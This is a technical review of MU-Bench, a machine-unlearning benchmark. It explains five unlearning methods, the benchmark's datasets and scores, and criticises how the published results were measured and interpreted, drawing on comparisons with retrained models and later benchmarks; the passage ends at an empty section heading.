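# MU-Bench: a benchmark for machine unlearning across tasks and data types

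## Machine unlearning and the five methods MU-Bench compares

Machine unlearning is the task of changing a trained model so that chosen training data no longer influence it, without retraining it from scratch. MU-Bench is a benchmark and Python package for testing unlearning methods on images, text, image-text pairs, speech and video. In *MU-Bench* (2024), Jiali Cheng and Hadi Amiri of the University of Massachusetts Lowell define the task by splitting the training data into the deletion set, D_f, which holds the samples to forget, and the remaining set, D_r, which holds the rest. The original model, f, learned from both. An unlearning method turns f into the unlearned model, f′, which should keep as little trace of D_f as possible and still do as well as f on the test set, D_Test, which was not used in training.

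The retrained model is trained from scratch on D_r alone. Because it was never trained on D_f, *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats it as the gold standard that an unlearned model should match. Cheng and Amiri score methods without using a retrained model.

### Why anyone wants a model to forget

The usual motive for unlearning is a deletion request. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right to have a company erase their personal data. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, point out that deleting a stored record is not enough if a model has already trained on it, because the model can leak it. In a membership inference attack, for instance, an attacker uses a model's outputs to guess whether a given sample was in its training data. In their example, anyone who learns that a person's record was used to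 train a model that predicts bankruptcy risk may also learn that person's financial history.

A simple form of the attack works because models tend to have lower error on samples they trained on. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, train a small classifier to separate the unlearned model's losses on D_f from its losses on test samples. If the classifier gets only 50% accuracy, no better than chance, the deleted samples look like samples the model never saw.

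A company may also want to remove data for reasons that have little to do with privacy, such as outdated records, wrong labels or harmful biases. Kurmanji and colleagues argue that what counts as "forgetting" depends on the reason. If the aim is to remove a bias, the model should never repeat the bad label, so its error on D_f should be as high as possible. For privacy, the error should be only as high as a retrained model's, because an unusually bad answer can reveal that the sample was deleted.

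Retraining would serve all these purposes, but it is slow. Fan and colleagues needed 43 minutes to retrain a small image classifier after removing 10% of its data, and under 3 minutes to unlearn the same data with their own method. Waiting 43 minutes once is bearable, but retraining for every new request, or retraining a large image generator, is less so. Retraining also requires that the owner still has D_r.

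### The comparison problem in 2024

By 2024 there were many unlearning methods but no good way to rank them. Cheng and Amiri objected that researchers deleted different samples from different trained models, scored the results with different measures, and mostly tested on only one task or type of data.

The papers behind the five methods MU-Bench compares support this. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, removed a whole class or 100 images of one class. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, removed, among other things, all the rocket images from a broader class of vehicles. Fan and colleagues removed a random 10% or 50% of the images.

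These choices can determine whether an unlearning method appears to work. Golatkar and colleagues tested gradient reversal on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Reversing the gradient for a whole class raised the model's error on that class from 0% to 100%, the same as retraining did. When they used the same procedure and network to forget only 100 images of the class, the error on those images stayed at 0%, while a retrained model got 19% of them wrong.

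Bad-T, the method of Chundawat and colleagues, had an equally mixed record. They reported that accuracy on the deleted rocket images fell from 82% to 2%, close to the retrained model's 3%, while accuracy on the remaining data fell by less than one point. Kurmanji and colleagues found that it forgot poorly in all three of their applications and damaged the model. However, they wrote their own version because no code was available to them, and they deleted different data. The two papers alone don't show which of these differences matters.

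MU-Bench therefore gives everyone the same deleted samples and original models. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) still describes the benchmarks for models that combine text and images as limited, even after several new ones.

### The five methods

Cheng and Amiri tested NegGrad, RandLabel, Bad-T, SCRUB and SalUn. Researchers still use them, or close variants, as baselines. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) compares against random labelling, SCRUB and simplified SalUn, and *RULER* (2026) compares against SCRUB and a version of Bad-T.

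In the formulas below, ℓ(f′(x), y) is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for a classifier. It equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to label y for input x. Σ_f and Σ_r are sums over D_f and D_r, which hold N_f and N_r samples. KL(p ‖ q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probability distribution p is from q and is zero when the two are identical.

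**NegGrad** runs training backwards. Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss; NegGrad moves them in the direction that raises it on D_f. In other words, it minimises

−(1/N_f) Σ_f ℓ(f′(x), y)

Golatkar and colleagues used NegGrad only as a baseline for their own method. They describe it in one place as fine-tuning on all the data with the gradient reversed for D_f, and in another as training on D_f alone. Kurmanji and colleagues keep the name NegGrad for training on D_f alone and call the version that also trains normally on D_r NegGrad+. MU-Bench's classification lists nothing that protects D_r under NegGrad, so MU-Bench means the weaker version. It is weaker because cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the negated loss can keep falling for as long as training runs, and no term penalizes the loss of the model's other knowledge.

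**RandLabel** comes from Graves and colleagues, who simply call it "unlearning". They give each sample in D_f a randomly chosen wrong label y′ and then train the original model for a few more iterations on the edited dataset:

Σ_f ℓ(f′(x), y′) + Σ_r ℓ(f′(x), y)

When the deletion set is a handful of samples rather than a class, Graves and colleagues replace each sample with several copies, each with a random wrong label. The method needs access to the deletion set while it runs, which they consider acceptable because the law allows up to a month for deletion.

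**Bad-T** changes the target from a label to another model's output. Chundawat and colleagues use two "teachers" and a "student", an arrangement in which training pulls the student's output probabilities towards a teacher's. The student starts as a copy of f. On D_r its teacher is f itself. On D_f its teacher is g, a network with random weights that has learned nothing, which the paper calls the incompetent teacher. For each sample the loss is

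KL(g(x) ‖ f′(x)) if x is in D_f, and KL(f(x) ‖ f′(x)) if x is in D_r

Training uses all of D_f but only a small subset of D_r. The purpose of g is to make the answers on D_f random instead of reliably wrong.

**SCRUB** has a single teacher, the original model, and the student both follows it and moves away from it. Kurmanji and colleagues first tried only to maximise the distance between student and teacher on D_f, and found that performance on D_r fell as well. So they added two terms that hold D_r in place:

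(α/N_r) Σ_r KL(f(x) ‖ f′(x)) + (γ/N_r) Σ_r ℓ(f′(x), y) − (1/N_f) Σ_f KL(f(x) ‖ f′(x))

where α and γ are weights that the user sets. Optimising everything at once made the loss oscillate. SCRUB therefore alternates: one pass over D_f that pushes the student away from the teacher, then one pass over D_r that pulls it back, with some extra passes over D_r at the end.

The result is a high error on D_f, which suits bias removal but can hurt privacy. For privacy, the authors add a "rewind" to the earlier checkpoint whose error on D_f best matches the error on comparable unseen samples. In one test, a ResNet image classifier had to forget part of a class. The membership attack was 78% accurate against plain SCRUB, 59% after rewinding, and 54% against a retrained model.

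**SalUn**, short for saliency unlearning, is random labelling confined to part of the network. Fan and colleagues compute the gradient of the loss on D_f at the original weights. A weight with a large gradient, positive or negative, is one to which the model's performance on D_f is sensitive. They set the threshold at the median, so about half the weights qualify and the rest stay frozen. The qualifying weights then train on

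(1/N_f) Σ_f ℓ(f′(x), y′) + (α/N_r) Σ_r ℓ(f′(x), y)

The choice of weights seems to matter. When the authors made an image generator forget "airplane" by changing a random half of its weights instead of the selected half, some of the output turned to noise and pictures of other classes got worse.

### One mislabelled image

RandLabel and Bad-T both replace the target for each deleted sample, but in different ways. Suppose a 100-class image set contains a photograph of a leopard labelled "tiger", and the owner puts it in D_f. The original model has memorised the mistake and gives "tiger" a probability of 97%, with the other 3% spread evenly over the remaining classes.

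RandLabel gives the image a new, randomly chosen wrong label, say "bottle". The loss on this image starts at about 8.1, drops to 4.6 if the model gives all 100 classes equal probability, and keeps dropping towards zero as the probability of "bottle" approaches 100%. With enough training, the model memorises this wrong label in place of the earlier one. Bad-T compares the same starting output with that of an untrained network, which gives each class a probability of roughly 1%. Its loss starts at about 3.4 and reaches zero when the model gives every class equal probability, at which point the loss no longer changes the model.

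Neither loss trains the model to label the photograph "leopard". The model can learn that answer only from the correctly labelled leopards in D_r, but Bad-T uses few of those, and its training on this image counteracts their effect. A test by Kurmanji and colleagues suggests that this hurts accuracy in practice. They swapped the labels of 100 images between two classes, trained a ResNet on the result, and then unlearned those 100 images. Error on test images of the two classes was 56% before unlearning, 47% after Bad-T, 19% after SCRUB and 24% after retraining.

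The case for Bad-T is better on privacy. Chundawat and colleagues imagine a model that has unlearned Boeing aircraft and now classifies every Boeing as an animal or a mushroom, while still recognising other aeroplanes. Such consistent errors show that the model can still pick out a Boeing. Fully random output has a similar problem, because a model that had never seen a particular Boeing would still guess "aeroplane". Chundawat and colleagues acknowledge that random output is not ideal either.

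### A classification by three choices

Cheng and Amiri place these five methods, along with six others and exact retraining, in one teacher-student scheme. Every method trains a student, f′, but the methods differ in how they measure what the model knows, how they corrupt that knowledge on D_f, and how they keep it on D_r. Cheng and Amiri also note whether each method changes all the weights or only some.

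| Method | Knowledge measured by | Corrupted on D_f through | Kept on D_r through | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegGrad | Task loss | Reversed gradient | Nothing | All |
| RandLabel | Task loss | Wrong labels | Task loss | All |
| Bad-T | Output scores (logits) | Incompetent teacher | Original model's outputs | All |
| SCRUB | Task loss on D_f (its own paper: KL divergence) | Reversed gradient | Task loss and original model's outputs | All |
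| SalUn | Task loss | Wrong labels | Task loss | About half |

The SCRUB row needs a correction. Cheng and Amiri list task loss as its measure on D_f, which would make its forgetting step the same as NegGrad's. In SCRUB's own loss, the D_f term is the KL divergence from the original model and does not use the true label. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) also describes the step as gradient ascent on the task loss, while *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) gives the KL version. The error is probably minor for a classifier, because the two quantities are almost equal when f puts nearly all its probability on the training label, as it usually does for data it has memorised. They differ when f spreads its probability over several outputs, which is common in text generation because many next words are plausible.

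The scheme also doesn't clearly separate two of its measures, "logit" and "representation". It defines "representation" as the KL divergence between output distributions, which is exactly Bad-T's loss, yet it labels Bad-T "logit". Claims that one measure of knowledge works better than another should therefore be based on the loss functions rather than the scheme's labels.

The scheme is more useful for adapting a method to a new kind of task, because it shows which part has to change. RandLabel needs a wrong label, but a text generator has no list of classes to draw one from. Cheng and Amiri instead keep the input x from D_f and replace its correct output y with an output y′ from a sample in D_r, the remaining data. In a summarisation task, the model trains on a conversation to be forgotten paired with the summary of a different conversation, as if that summary were correct. For Bad-T, they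 compare student and teacher at every token (the word or piece of a word that the model predicts at each step) instead of once per sample.

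## Setting up a test: datasets, deleted samples, models and scores

To run a MU-Bench test, a researcher picks a dataset, a deletion ratio, an original model and an unlearning method. Cheng and Amiri fixed everything else in advance, including which samples belong to the deleted set D_f and the original model's starting weights.

### The nine datasets

In six of the datasets, the model chooses from a fixed list of answers, such as the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. In the last three, it produces text or an image. "New" marks tasks and data types that nobody had used to test unlearning before, according to Cheng and Amiri.

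| Dataset | Task | Data | Training samples | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Image classification | Images | 50,000 | |
| IMDB | Telling positive film reviews from negative ones | Text | 25,000 | |
| DDI-2013 | Finding relations between drugs in biomedical text | Text | 25,000 | Yes |
| NLVR2 | Judging whether a sentence fits two images | Image pairs with text | 62,000 | |
| Speech Commands | Recognising a spoken keyword | Speech | 85,000 | Yes |
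| UCF101 | Naming the action in a clip | Video | 9,300 | Yes |
| SAMSum | Summarising a chat | Text | 14,000 | |
| BioFact | Writing about a person's life | Text | 183 | Yes |
| Tiny ImageNet | Generating an image from a prompt | Images with text | 20,000 | |

BioFact, listed on the project page as "Celeb Profile", contains factual descriptions of 183 celebrities. Cheng and Amiri chose real people because language models' training text already includes facts about them. MU-Bench has no graph, recommendation or retrieval tasks, though Cheng and Amiri plan to add more tasks.

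### Which samples to delete

For each dataset, Cheng and Amiri drew random deletion sets of 1% to 10% of the training data, in steps of 1%. Deleting 1% removes 500 images from CIFAR-100 but only 93 clips from UCF101. On BioFact, the deletion sets range from about 2 people to about 18, so a score at the low end depends heavily on which two people were drawn.

Chance affects scores on the larger datasets too. In *MUBox*, a rival framework for image classifiers, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) point out that a random draw can be unusually easy or hard to forget. They therefore also test deleting the samples with the lowest loss in the original model (their worst case) or the highest (their best case). MU-Bench's fixed deletion sets make comparisons between methods fair, but they don't show how much a score would change with another draw. Cheng and Amiri repeat each experiment with five random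 seeds, which helps with chance in training but not in the choice of D_f.

Duplicates can also spoil a random split. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) found in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* that MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions. When they split it at random, about half the questions to be forgotten were also in the remaining set, so the model kept learning them. Cheng and Amiri describe no check for duplicates in their nine datasets.

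### The original model

MU-Bench comes with original models in 20 architectures and 34 sizes. The CIFAR-100 models include ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers and several vision transformers. Speech Commands has versions of HuBERT, Wav2Vec2.0 and Whisper, UCF101 has two sizes of VideoMAE, and SAMSum has four sizes of the text model T5. The paper's main text and appendix list slightly different models (only the main text includes the small version of the ViT image model), so it is worth checking that a size exists before planning a study around it.

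Most of these models have trained on the relevant MU-Bench dataset. The exceptions are the language models Alpaca and Vicuna, used for BioFact, and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, used for Tiny ImageNet. Cheng and Amiri used these models as released. They assume that the celebrities' details were in the language models' training text, and they offer no evidence that Stable Diffusion trained on the 20,000 images. On these two datasets, a test therefore measures whether a method can suppress something the model has learned, possibly from data other than the samples in D_f.

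Khan and colleagues would first want evidence that the model had memorised the data, because they argue that an unlearning score means little otherwise. They refuse to interpret results from any setting that fails this check. One published benchmark, MLLMU-Bench, failed it under their training recipe.

### Running the package

The user writes the four choices into a short settings block and calls one function, which runs the unlearning and the evaluation. The paper's example removes 5% of NLVR2, about 3,100 samples, from the ViLT model using MultiDelete, an earlier method by the same researchers. Users can also substitute their own model or data.

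In their own experiments, Cheng and Amiri tried four learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.0005, and kept the best. They stopped any method that took longer than retraining would. They don't say which score they used to choose the learning rate, and the choice of score could change the ranking. A high rate usually lowers the score on D_f and damages performance on everything else, so selecting on D_f may produce quite different models from selecting on D_Test.

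The software looks unfinished. As of February 2026, Cheng and Amiri's repository had an install command (`pip install mubench`) and functions for loading the deletion sets and original models, but no published releases. Its planned updates included more methods and architectures, with the date given as "[month/year]". The example for users with their own model can't run as printed, because it calls the data-loading function before importing it or creating the settings that function needs.

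Cheng and Amiri also announced that checkpoints for all the original models were available and that a leaderboard would rank methods overall and by task. In early 2026, neither their repository nor their project page showed a ranking. Several passages on the project page belong to an unrelated project about recovering a model's weights from before fine-tuning. Anyone who wants to build on MU-Bench should first check that the deletion sets and checkpoints they need still load.

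### The five scores

| Score | Better |
|---|---|
| Performance on D_Test | Higher |
| Performance on D_f | Lower |
| Performance on D_r | Higher |
| Unlearning time | Lower |
| Success rate of a membership inference attack | Lower |

"Performance" means accuracy for the classification tasks. For image generation, it is a CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt.

The last two scores, attack success and unlearning time, are hard to use as published. Cheng and Amiri's appendix gives the same five numbers for both, in per cent in one table and in hours in the other, so at least one table must be wrong. The numbers are 8.6 for NegGrad, 10.7 for RandLabel, 14.7 for Bad-T, 10.8 for SCRUB and 11.5 for SalUn.

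Even with correct numbers, a lower attack success rate is not always better. Suppose an attacker tries to separate deleted samples from an equal number of unseen ones and is right only 30% of the time. The attacker could reverse every guess and be right 70% of the time. Khan and colleagues therefore measure how far the success rate is from 50% in either direction. Cheng and Amiri don't describe their attack, so it is unclear what success rate pure guessing would give.

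### What a model should score on deleted data

The score on D_f has a similar problem, which matters more because this score is MU-Bench's main measure of forgetting. Suppose a CIFAR-100 classifier gets 99% of its training images right and 80% of the test images. Its owner deletes a random 5% of the training images, or 2,500. A model retrained without those images should get about 80% of them right, as it does on the test images (perhaps slightly fewer, since it had less training data). This doesn't indicate a leak, because the model can learn to recognise a deleted leopard from the 475 or so of the 500 leopards still in D_r.

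The table compares three unlearned models, X, Y and Z, which all still score 80% on the test set. The last column shows how often a very simple attacker would be right about whether an image was deleted or unseen, given equal numbers of each and knowing only whether the model labels the image correctly.

| Model | Correct on D_f | Correct on D_Test | Attacker is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 80% | 60% |
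| Retrained | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| X | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Y | 40% | 80% | 70% |
| Z | 1% | 80% | 90% |

X behaves like a model that was never trained on the deleted data, even though it has the worst D_f score of the unlearned models. Z has the best D_f score, but it labels 80% of ordinary images correctly and almost none of the deleted ones, so an attacker only has to guess "deleted" whenever Z is wrong. On this simple test, Z leaks more about its deleted data than the original model did.

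Cheng and Amiri warn that an excessively low score on D_f might reveal that a sample was in the data, and they say a "reasonably low" score is preferable. But they leave the right level to future work and keep "lower is better" as the rule. In their abstract, they even present random performance on D_f, which is 1% in this example, as a capability of Bad-T and SCRUB.

The confusion in MU-Bench also appears in *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025). The paper sets the target for D_f at the level of a model that never trained on the data, then explains this level as random guessing "or its baseline generalization performance on unseen data". For the classifier above, random guessing gives 1% and performance on unseen data is 80%.

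MU-Bench draws its deleted samples at random from ordinary data, so a model retrained without them should do about as well on D_f as on any other unseen data. A low score on D_f would be the right aim if the owner were removing wrong labels or an entire class.

Because the deleted samples are chosen at random, the score on D_Test is a good estimate of what a retrained model would score on D_f, provided the training and test data come from the same source. Readers of MU-Bench's results can therefore look at the gap between the D_f and D_Test scores, instead of the D_f score alone, without any retraining. A gap of zero is necessary but not sufficient for good unlearning, since two models can have the same accuracy and still differ in their confidence or internal workings.

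Treating a lower score on D_f as better is a fair guide for cautious unlearning but a bad one for methods that overshoot. Khan and colleagues compared 234 unlearned vision-language models, produced with six methods at three learning rates, with models trained only on the remaining data. Among unlearned models that kept at least 70% accuracy on the remaining data, those with lower D_f scores were usually closer to the retrained model's scores. This is expected because a model that has memorised D_f starts well above the retrained model's score and has to come down. Stronger updates pushed the D_f score too low and badly damaged the model. Among these damaged models, ranking the methods by D_f score reversed their order of closeness to the retrained model.

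### Should a retrained model be the standard?

Comparing each method with a retrained model would catch overshooting directly. Cheng and Amiri call that comparison "an inappropriate design choice", for four reasons.

MU-Bench argues that an unlearned model can forget well even if its weights are very different from a retrained model's, and that models trained on completely different data can have matching weights. This is a good reason not to compare weights, as one of the scores in MUBox does, but most comparisons with retrained models use outputs. And if two models had identical weights, they would give identical answers to everything, so they would also get the same performance scores in MU-Bench.

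Cheng and Amiri next object that a retrained model often does well on D_f and so can't guarantee privacy. In the CIFAR-100 example, doing well on D_f is ordinary generalisation rather than a leak. The objection is stronger when D_r contains the same information as D_f. If a company deletes one article about a person and keeps five others, a model retrained on the five may still give out that person's address. The person who asked for the deletion could reasonably complain, but the fault would lie in the choice of D_f. Cheng and Amiri define unlearning as removing the influence of D_f, and the retrained model has no such influence to remove.

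Cheng and Amiri correctly point out that sometimes nobody can say exactly what D_r is. For example, an owner who wants to remove toxicity or an artistic style from a model may be unable to list the samples responsible. But in most of MU-Bench they chose D_f themselves, so D_r is the rest of the dataset. Their point applies to the tests of Stable Diffusion and the two language models, whose original training data is enormous and only loosely connected to D_f.

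The remaining practical argument is that retraining takes a lot of compute and the data may be confidential or gone. This is decisive for a company that has to honour a deletion request, since it would not need unlearning if it could retrain. Benchmark developers, however, can retrain once and publish the result for everyone. One retrained model for each of MU-Bench's 34 model sizes and ten deletion ratios would take 340 training runs. That is out of reach for the largest models but feasible for a ResNet on CIFAR-100.

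### Benchmarks that supply the retrained models

*Data-Unlearn-Bench* (Rinberg, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) did this on a larger scale for two image datasets. It provides ten deletion sets for CIFAR-10 and three for Living-17, a subset of the ImageNet photo collection, with at least 100 retrained models for each set. It also provides at least 100 original models for each dataset.

Their score, KLoM (KL divergence of margins), comes from Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*. It starts from the margin, a measure of how strongly a model favours the correct label y for an input x:

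φ(x) = z_y − log Σ_{k≠y} exp(z_k)

Here z_k is the model's raw output score for class k. The margin equals log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The margin is 0 when p is 50%, about 1.4 at 80%, 4.6 at 99% and −4.6 at 1%.

One retrained model is not enough, because two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models. Rinberg and colleagues therefore compute the margin for x in 100 retrained models and sort the results into a histogram with 20 bins. They do the same for 100 unlearned models, each made by applying the method to a different original model. KLoM is the KL divergence between the two histograms:

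KLoM(x) = KL(H_retrained(x) ‖ H_unlearned(x))

A score of 0 means that the histograms are identical, and the maximum is about 12. Suppose the retrained models' margins for a deleted photograph cluster around 1.4. A method gets a bad score if it leaves the margins at 4.6, because it has forgotten too little, or pushes them to −4.6, because it has forgotten too much. Georgiev and colleagues calculate KLoM for samples from D_f, D_r and a separate validation set, so a method can't score well by making the model guess at random.

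This solves the problem of X, Y and Z. Users avoid the retraining but still have to run their method 100 times for each deletion set, whereas Cheng and Amiri ran theirs five times. Data-Unlearn-Bench also covers only image classification with small networks, though it proposes a version for language models that would compute a margin at every token.

Benchmarks can supply a clean model for larger systems too. *SALMUBench*, a benchmark for models that link images and text, includes a clean model trained from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs without the data to be forgotten.

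### Comparing more than the answers

Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one is only useful if the score used to compare them is a good one. For language models, researchers often compare how likely the two models are to give certain fixed answers. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe a case where this score improved greatly after unlearning, although the model still reproduced the deleted answers word for word. They instead sample 100 answers per question from each model and measure how probable those answers are under the other model. By this measure, many unlearning methods left the model further from the retrained one than it had been before unlearning.

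Khan and colleagues found a similar mismatch between a model's outputs and its activations, the numbers it computes internally to produce an answer. Of the 170 unlearned models that still worked well on the remaining data, 132 had moved closer to the retrained model in accuracy, but 159 had moved further from it in their activations. Different activations alone don't prove that the deleted data is still in the model. Khan and colleagues tested this more directly using models trained with the answer options in shuffled order. When they reordered the options of forgotten science questions, the unlearned models answered 25% correctly, compared with 6% for the retrained model. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) also concludes that a model can have good output scores and still contain recoverable traces of the deleted data, and calls for comparing its internal representations with a retrained model's.

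None of this helps an owner who cannot retrain, so researchers are still looking for other tests. Partly for that reason, Lu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *WaterDrum*, propose a watermark-based score for text models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, use the fact that training on a group of samples makes the model's outputs for them statistically dependent on each other. They split D_f into random halves, measure the dependence between the outputs for the two halves, and check whether it is closer to the dependence found in known training data or in unseen data.

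Zhang and colleagues still needed retrained models to check their test, because only with those could they be sure that the data had left no trace. The test worked best on large groups. With a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a deletion ratio of 5%, its F1 score, which is 1 for perfect classification, rose from 0.87 for groups of 400 images to 0.99 for groups of 2,000. With a smaller network and a 20% ratio, the score was only 0.45 for groups of 400. MU-Bench's CIFAR-100 deletion sets, with 500 to 5,000 images, are large enough to try the test on, but BioFact's, with at most 18 people, are too small.

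## Reading the results: which methods forgot what

Cheng and Amiri published their results in June 2024, and the newest of the five methods dates from 2023. They ran every method on all nine datasets.

MU-Bench shows most scores only as graphs and describes them in words, so the table gives the paper's verdicts. "Forgot" means the D_f score fell a lot while the other scores mostly held up. "Too little" means the D_f score stayed high, and "damage" means scores fell on all the data. For Tiny ImageNet, the percentages show how often an image classifier still recognised the deleted class in the generated pictures.

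| Dataset | NegGrad | RandLabel | Bad-T | SCRUB | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Damage | Too little | Near random on D_f, only 40% elsewhere | About the same score on all data | Too little |
| IMDB | Damage | Forgot | Too little | Too little | Forgot |
| DDI-2013 | Damage | Forgot | Too little | Forgot, slight damage | Forgot |
| NLVR2 | Damage | Forgot | Too little | Too little | Forgot, almost 0% on D_f |
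| Speech Commands | Too little | Too little | Damage | Damage | Too little |
| UCF101 | Too little | Too little | Too little | Too little | Too little |
| SAMSum, BioFact | Failed | Too little | Damage | Damage | Too little |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3.7% | 64.6% | 69.1% | 75.8% | 48.2% |

In their abstract, Cheng and Amiri call RandLabel and SalUn the most effective general methods. The table supports this only relative to the other methods, since both have clean successes on just three of the nine datasets. They also claim that Bad-T and SCRUB can reach random performance on D_f. Bad-T's result on CIFAR-100 fits this claim, but the model classified only 40% of the other images correctly. SCRUB succeeded only on DDI-2013, where the model lost some test performance.

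Cheng and Amiri's claim that SalUn beat all other methods at image generation by 5.1 points on average is also misleading. That figure is its distance from the mean of the other four (53.3%), and NegGrad scored far lower than SalUn, at 3.7%. NegGrad's score could come from ruined pictures, since a classifier would also fail to recognise an airplane in pure noise, although Cheng and Amiri report that no method did much harm on other prompts.

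### When there are only two answers

Two of the three successes for RandLabel and SalUn came on IMDB and NLVR2, where the model chooses between two answers, so a wrong label is always the opposite of the true one. Both methods therefore train the model to give the opposite answer, and its accuracy on D_f should fall from nearly 100% towards 0%, passing 50% on the way. The near-random score on IMDB may just mean that training stopped when accuracy was near 50%.

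On NLVR2, SalUn's accuracy on the deleted samples fell almost to 0%. Because the task has only two possible answers, anyone who knows that a sample was deleted can recover its original label by reversing the model's answer. Cheng and Amiri explain the IMDB result differently. They think wrong labels disrupt the dataset's biases and shortcuts better than reversed gradients do.

### Which failures would a retrained model share?

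MU-Bench has no retrained models, but *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (2024) retrained a ResNet-18 on similar data, leaving out a random part of CIFAR-100. That model still got 75% of the deleted images right, the same as on the test set. Bad-T's near-random result on CIFAR-100 is therefore more than 70 points too low.

SCRUB's result on CIFAR-100 is harder to judge because it scored about the same on D_f, D_r and D_Test. An owner should want similar scores on D_f and D_Test, but the retrained ResNet still got nearly 100% of the remaining images (D_r) right. SCRUB seems to have erased what the model had memorised about all its training images.

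SalUn does forget too little in some tests, though by less than MU-Bench suggests. *Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement* (2024) gives scores after deleting 10% of two image datasets:

| Accuracy on D_f | Retrained | SalUn | Bad-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | 100.0% | 98.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet (classification) | 85.3% | 95.8% | 93.2% |

On photographs of house numbers, Fan and colleagues found SalUn closer still. It got 4.3% of the deleted images wrong, while a retrained model got 5.0% wrong. Cheng and Amiri noticed that their CIFAR-100 results for SalUn differed from the original paper's, and suggested that the way D_f was sampled might be the reason. Another possible reason is that Fan and colleagues count a method as successful when it matches a retrained model, so 75% accuracy on D_f could be a success by their standard but a failure in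 MU-Bench.

The conclusion about UCF101 is the least convincing. Cheng and Amiri report that every method kept the model's performance on D_Test and D_r but left it above 90% on D_f. They attribute this to correlations between video frames, which the methods cannot remove. But *VideoMAE* (2022), which introduced the video model they used, reports 91.3% accuracy on UCF101 test clips without outside training data, and 96.1% after training on a larger video collection. A model retrained without the deleted clips should therefore also classify more than 90% of them correctly.

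It might even do better on deleted clips than on test clips. *UCF101* (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012) divides each action's clips into 25 groups of four to seven that share features such as the background or the actors. On its *UCF101* page, the Center for Research in Computer Vision asks users never to split a group between training and testing, because its clips come from one long video and splitting them would inflate the scores. Random deletion splits groups this way. If an owner deletes 10% of the clips, a deleted clip from a group of four has a 99.9% chance of leaving at least one companion in D_r. Deleting whole groups would be a better test.

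The UCF101 numbers are also inconsistent. In a separate table, Cheng and Amiri give an average D_f score of 76.6 for this dataset, which is impossible if every method scored above 90. If 76.6 is right, the methods on average forgot too much rather than too little.

The two text-generation failures probably differ. Summarising a chat is a general skill, so a model retrained without some SAMSum chats should still summarise them about as well as any unseen chat. But a celebrity's date of birth is hard to work out from other people's biographies. If RandLabel and SalUn leave such facts in place on BioFact, they have clearly failed to unlearn them.

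### Speech, a year later

Cheng and Amiri (2025), in *Speech Unlearning*, tested the same five methods again on Speech Commands and on a speaker identification task. For Speech Commands, they give these accuracies, averaged over seven models:

| Model | D_Test | D_f | D_r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.1% | 97.4% | 99.8% |
| NegGrad | 7.1% | 12.3% | 52.5% |
| RandLabel | 90.4% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
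| Bad-T | 8.6% | 10.7% | 72.7% |
| SCRUB | 8.5% | 11.2% | 72.2% |
| SalUn | 90.4% | 95.3% | 99.7% |

The fault of RandLabel and SalUn here is that they lose almost six points on the test set. MU-Bench concludes that they still remember too much, but the original model did almost as well on unseen recordings as on D_f, so there was little to forget. A retrained model would probably also get about 96% on D_f.

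The other three methods reduced the model's test accuracy to roughly chance, which is about 8% for 12 keywords. Of these, only NegGrad lacks a way to maintain performance on D_r, although Cheng and Amiri say that all three do. Bad-T and SCRUB both train on D_r. The NegGrad result also contradicts MU-Bench, where it removed too little on the same dataset.

The table also shows that the original model scores 2.4 points lower on D_f than on D_r. This is odd because D_f is a random sample of the training data, so the model should do equally well on both. Cheng and Amiri don't explain the difference.

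Speaker identification is a better test because the original model had more to forget. It scored 85.6% on D_f and 68.6% on the test set. RandLabel cut the D_f score to 33.4%, far below the test score, which fell to 59.5%. Bad-T brought the two scores within about three points of each other, but test accuracy fell to 52.7%.

Cheng and Amiri also conclude that speech is harder to unlearn than images or text. Their experiments include no image or text models for comparison, and no retrained speech models.

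*Alexa, can you forget me?* (Koudounas, Savelli and colleagues, 2025) did retrain. Its benchmark, UnSLU-BENCH, deletes all recordings by chosen speakers from models that interpret spoken commands. It measures performance with an F1 score that weights every type of command equally. On a dataset of simple commands, retraining lowered the score on the deleted recordings only from 1.00 to 0.997. On a harder dataset, SLURP, retraining lowered it from 1.00 to 0.71, while Bad-T and SCRUB left the same model at 0.999, so those two methods failed to forget the recordings as retraining did.

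NegGrad, the method that did worst in MU-Bench, usually came first in UnSLU-BENCH, partly because UnSLU-BENCH's overall score rewards speed and NegGrad was up to 1,748 times faster than retraining. The learning rate may matter too. Koudounas and colleagues used rates from 0.0000005 to 0.000005 for NegGrad, Bad-T and SCRUB, whereas the lowest rate in MU-Bench was 0.00001. When they varied NegGrad's rate, low values preserved the model but removed little, and high values removed more but ruined performance. Some of the damage in MU-Bench may therefore come from its learning rates.

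Unlearning in speech transcription is still an open problem. According to *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026), nobody had yet shown how to remove traces of a speaker from a transcription model while keeping its ability to transcribe that person's speech.

### Capacity, unfamiliar data and compute

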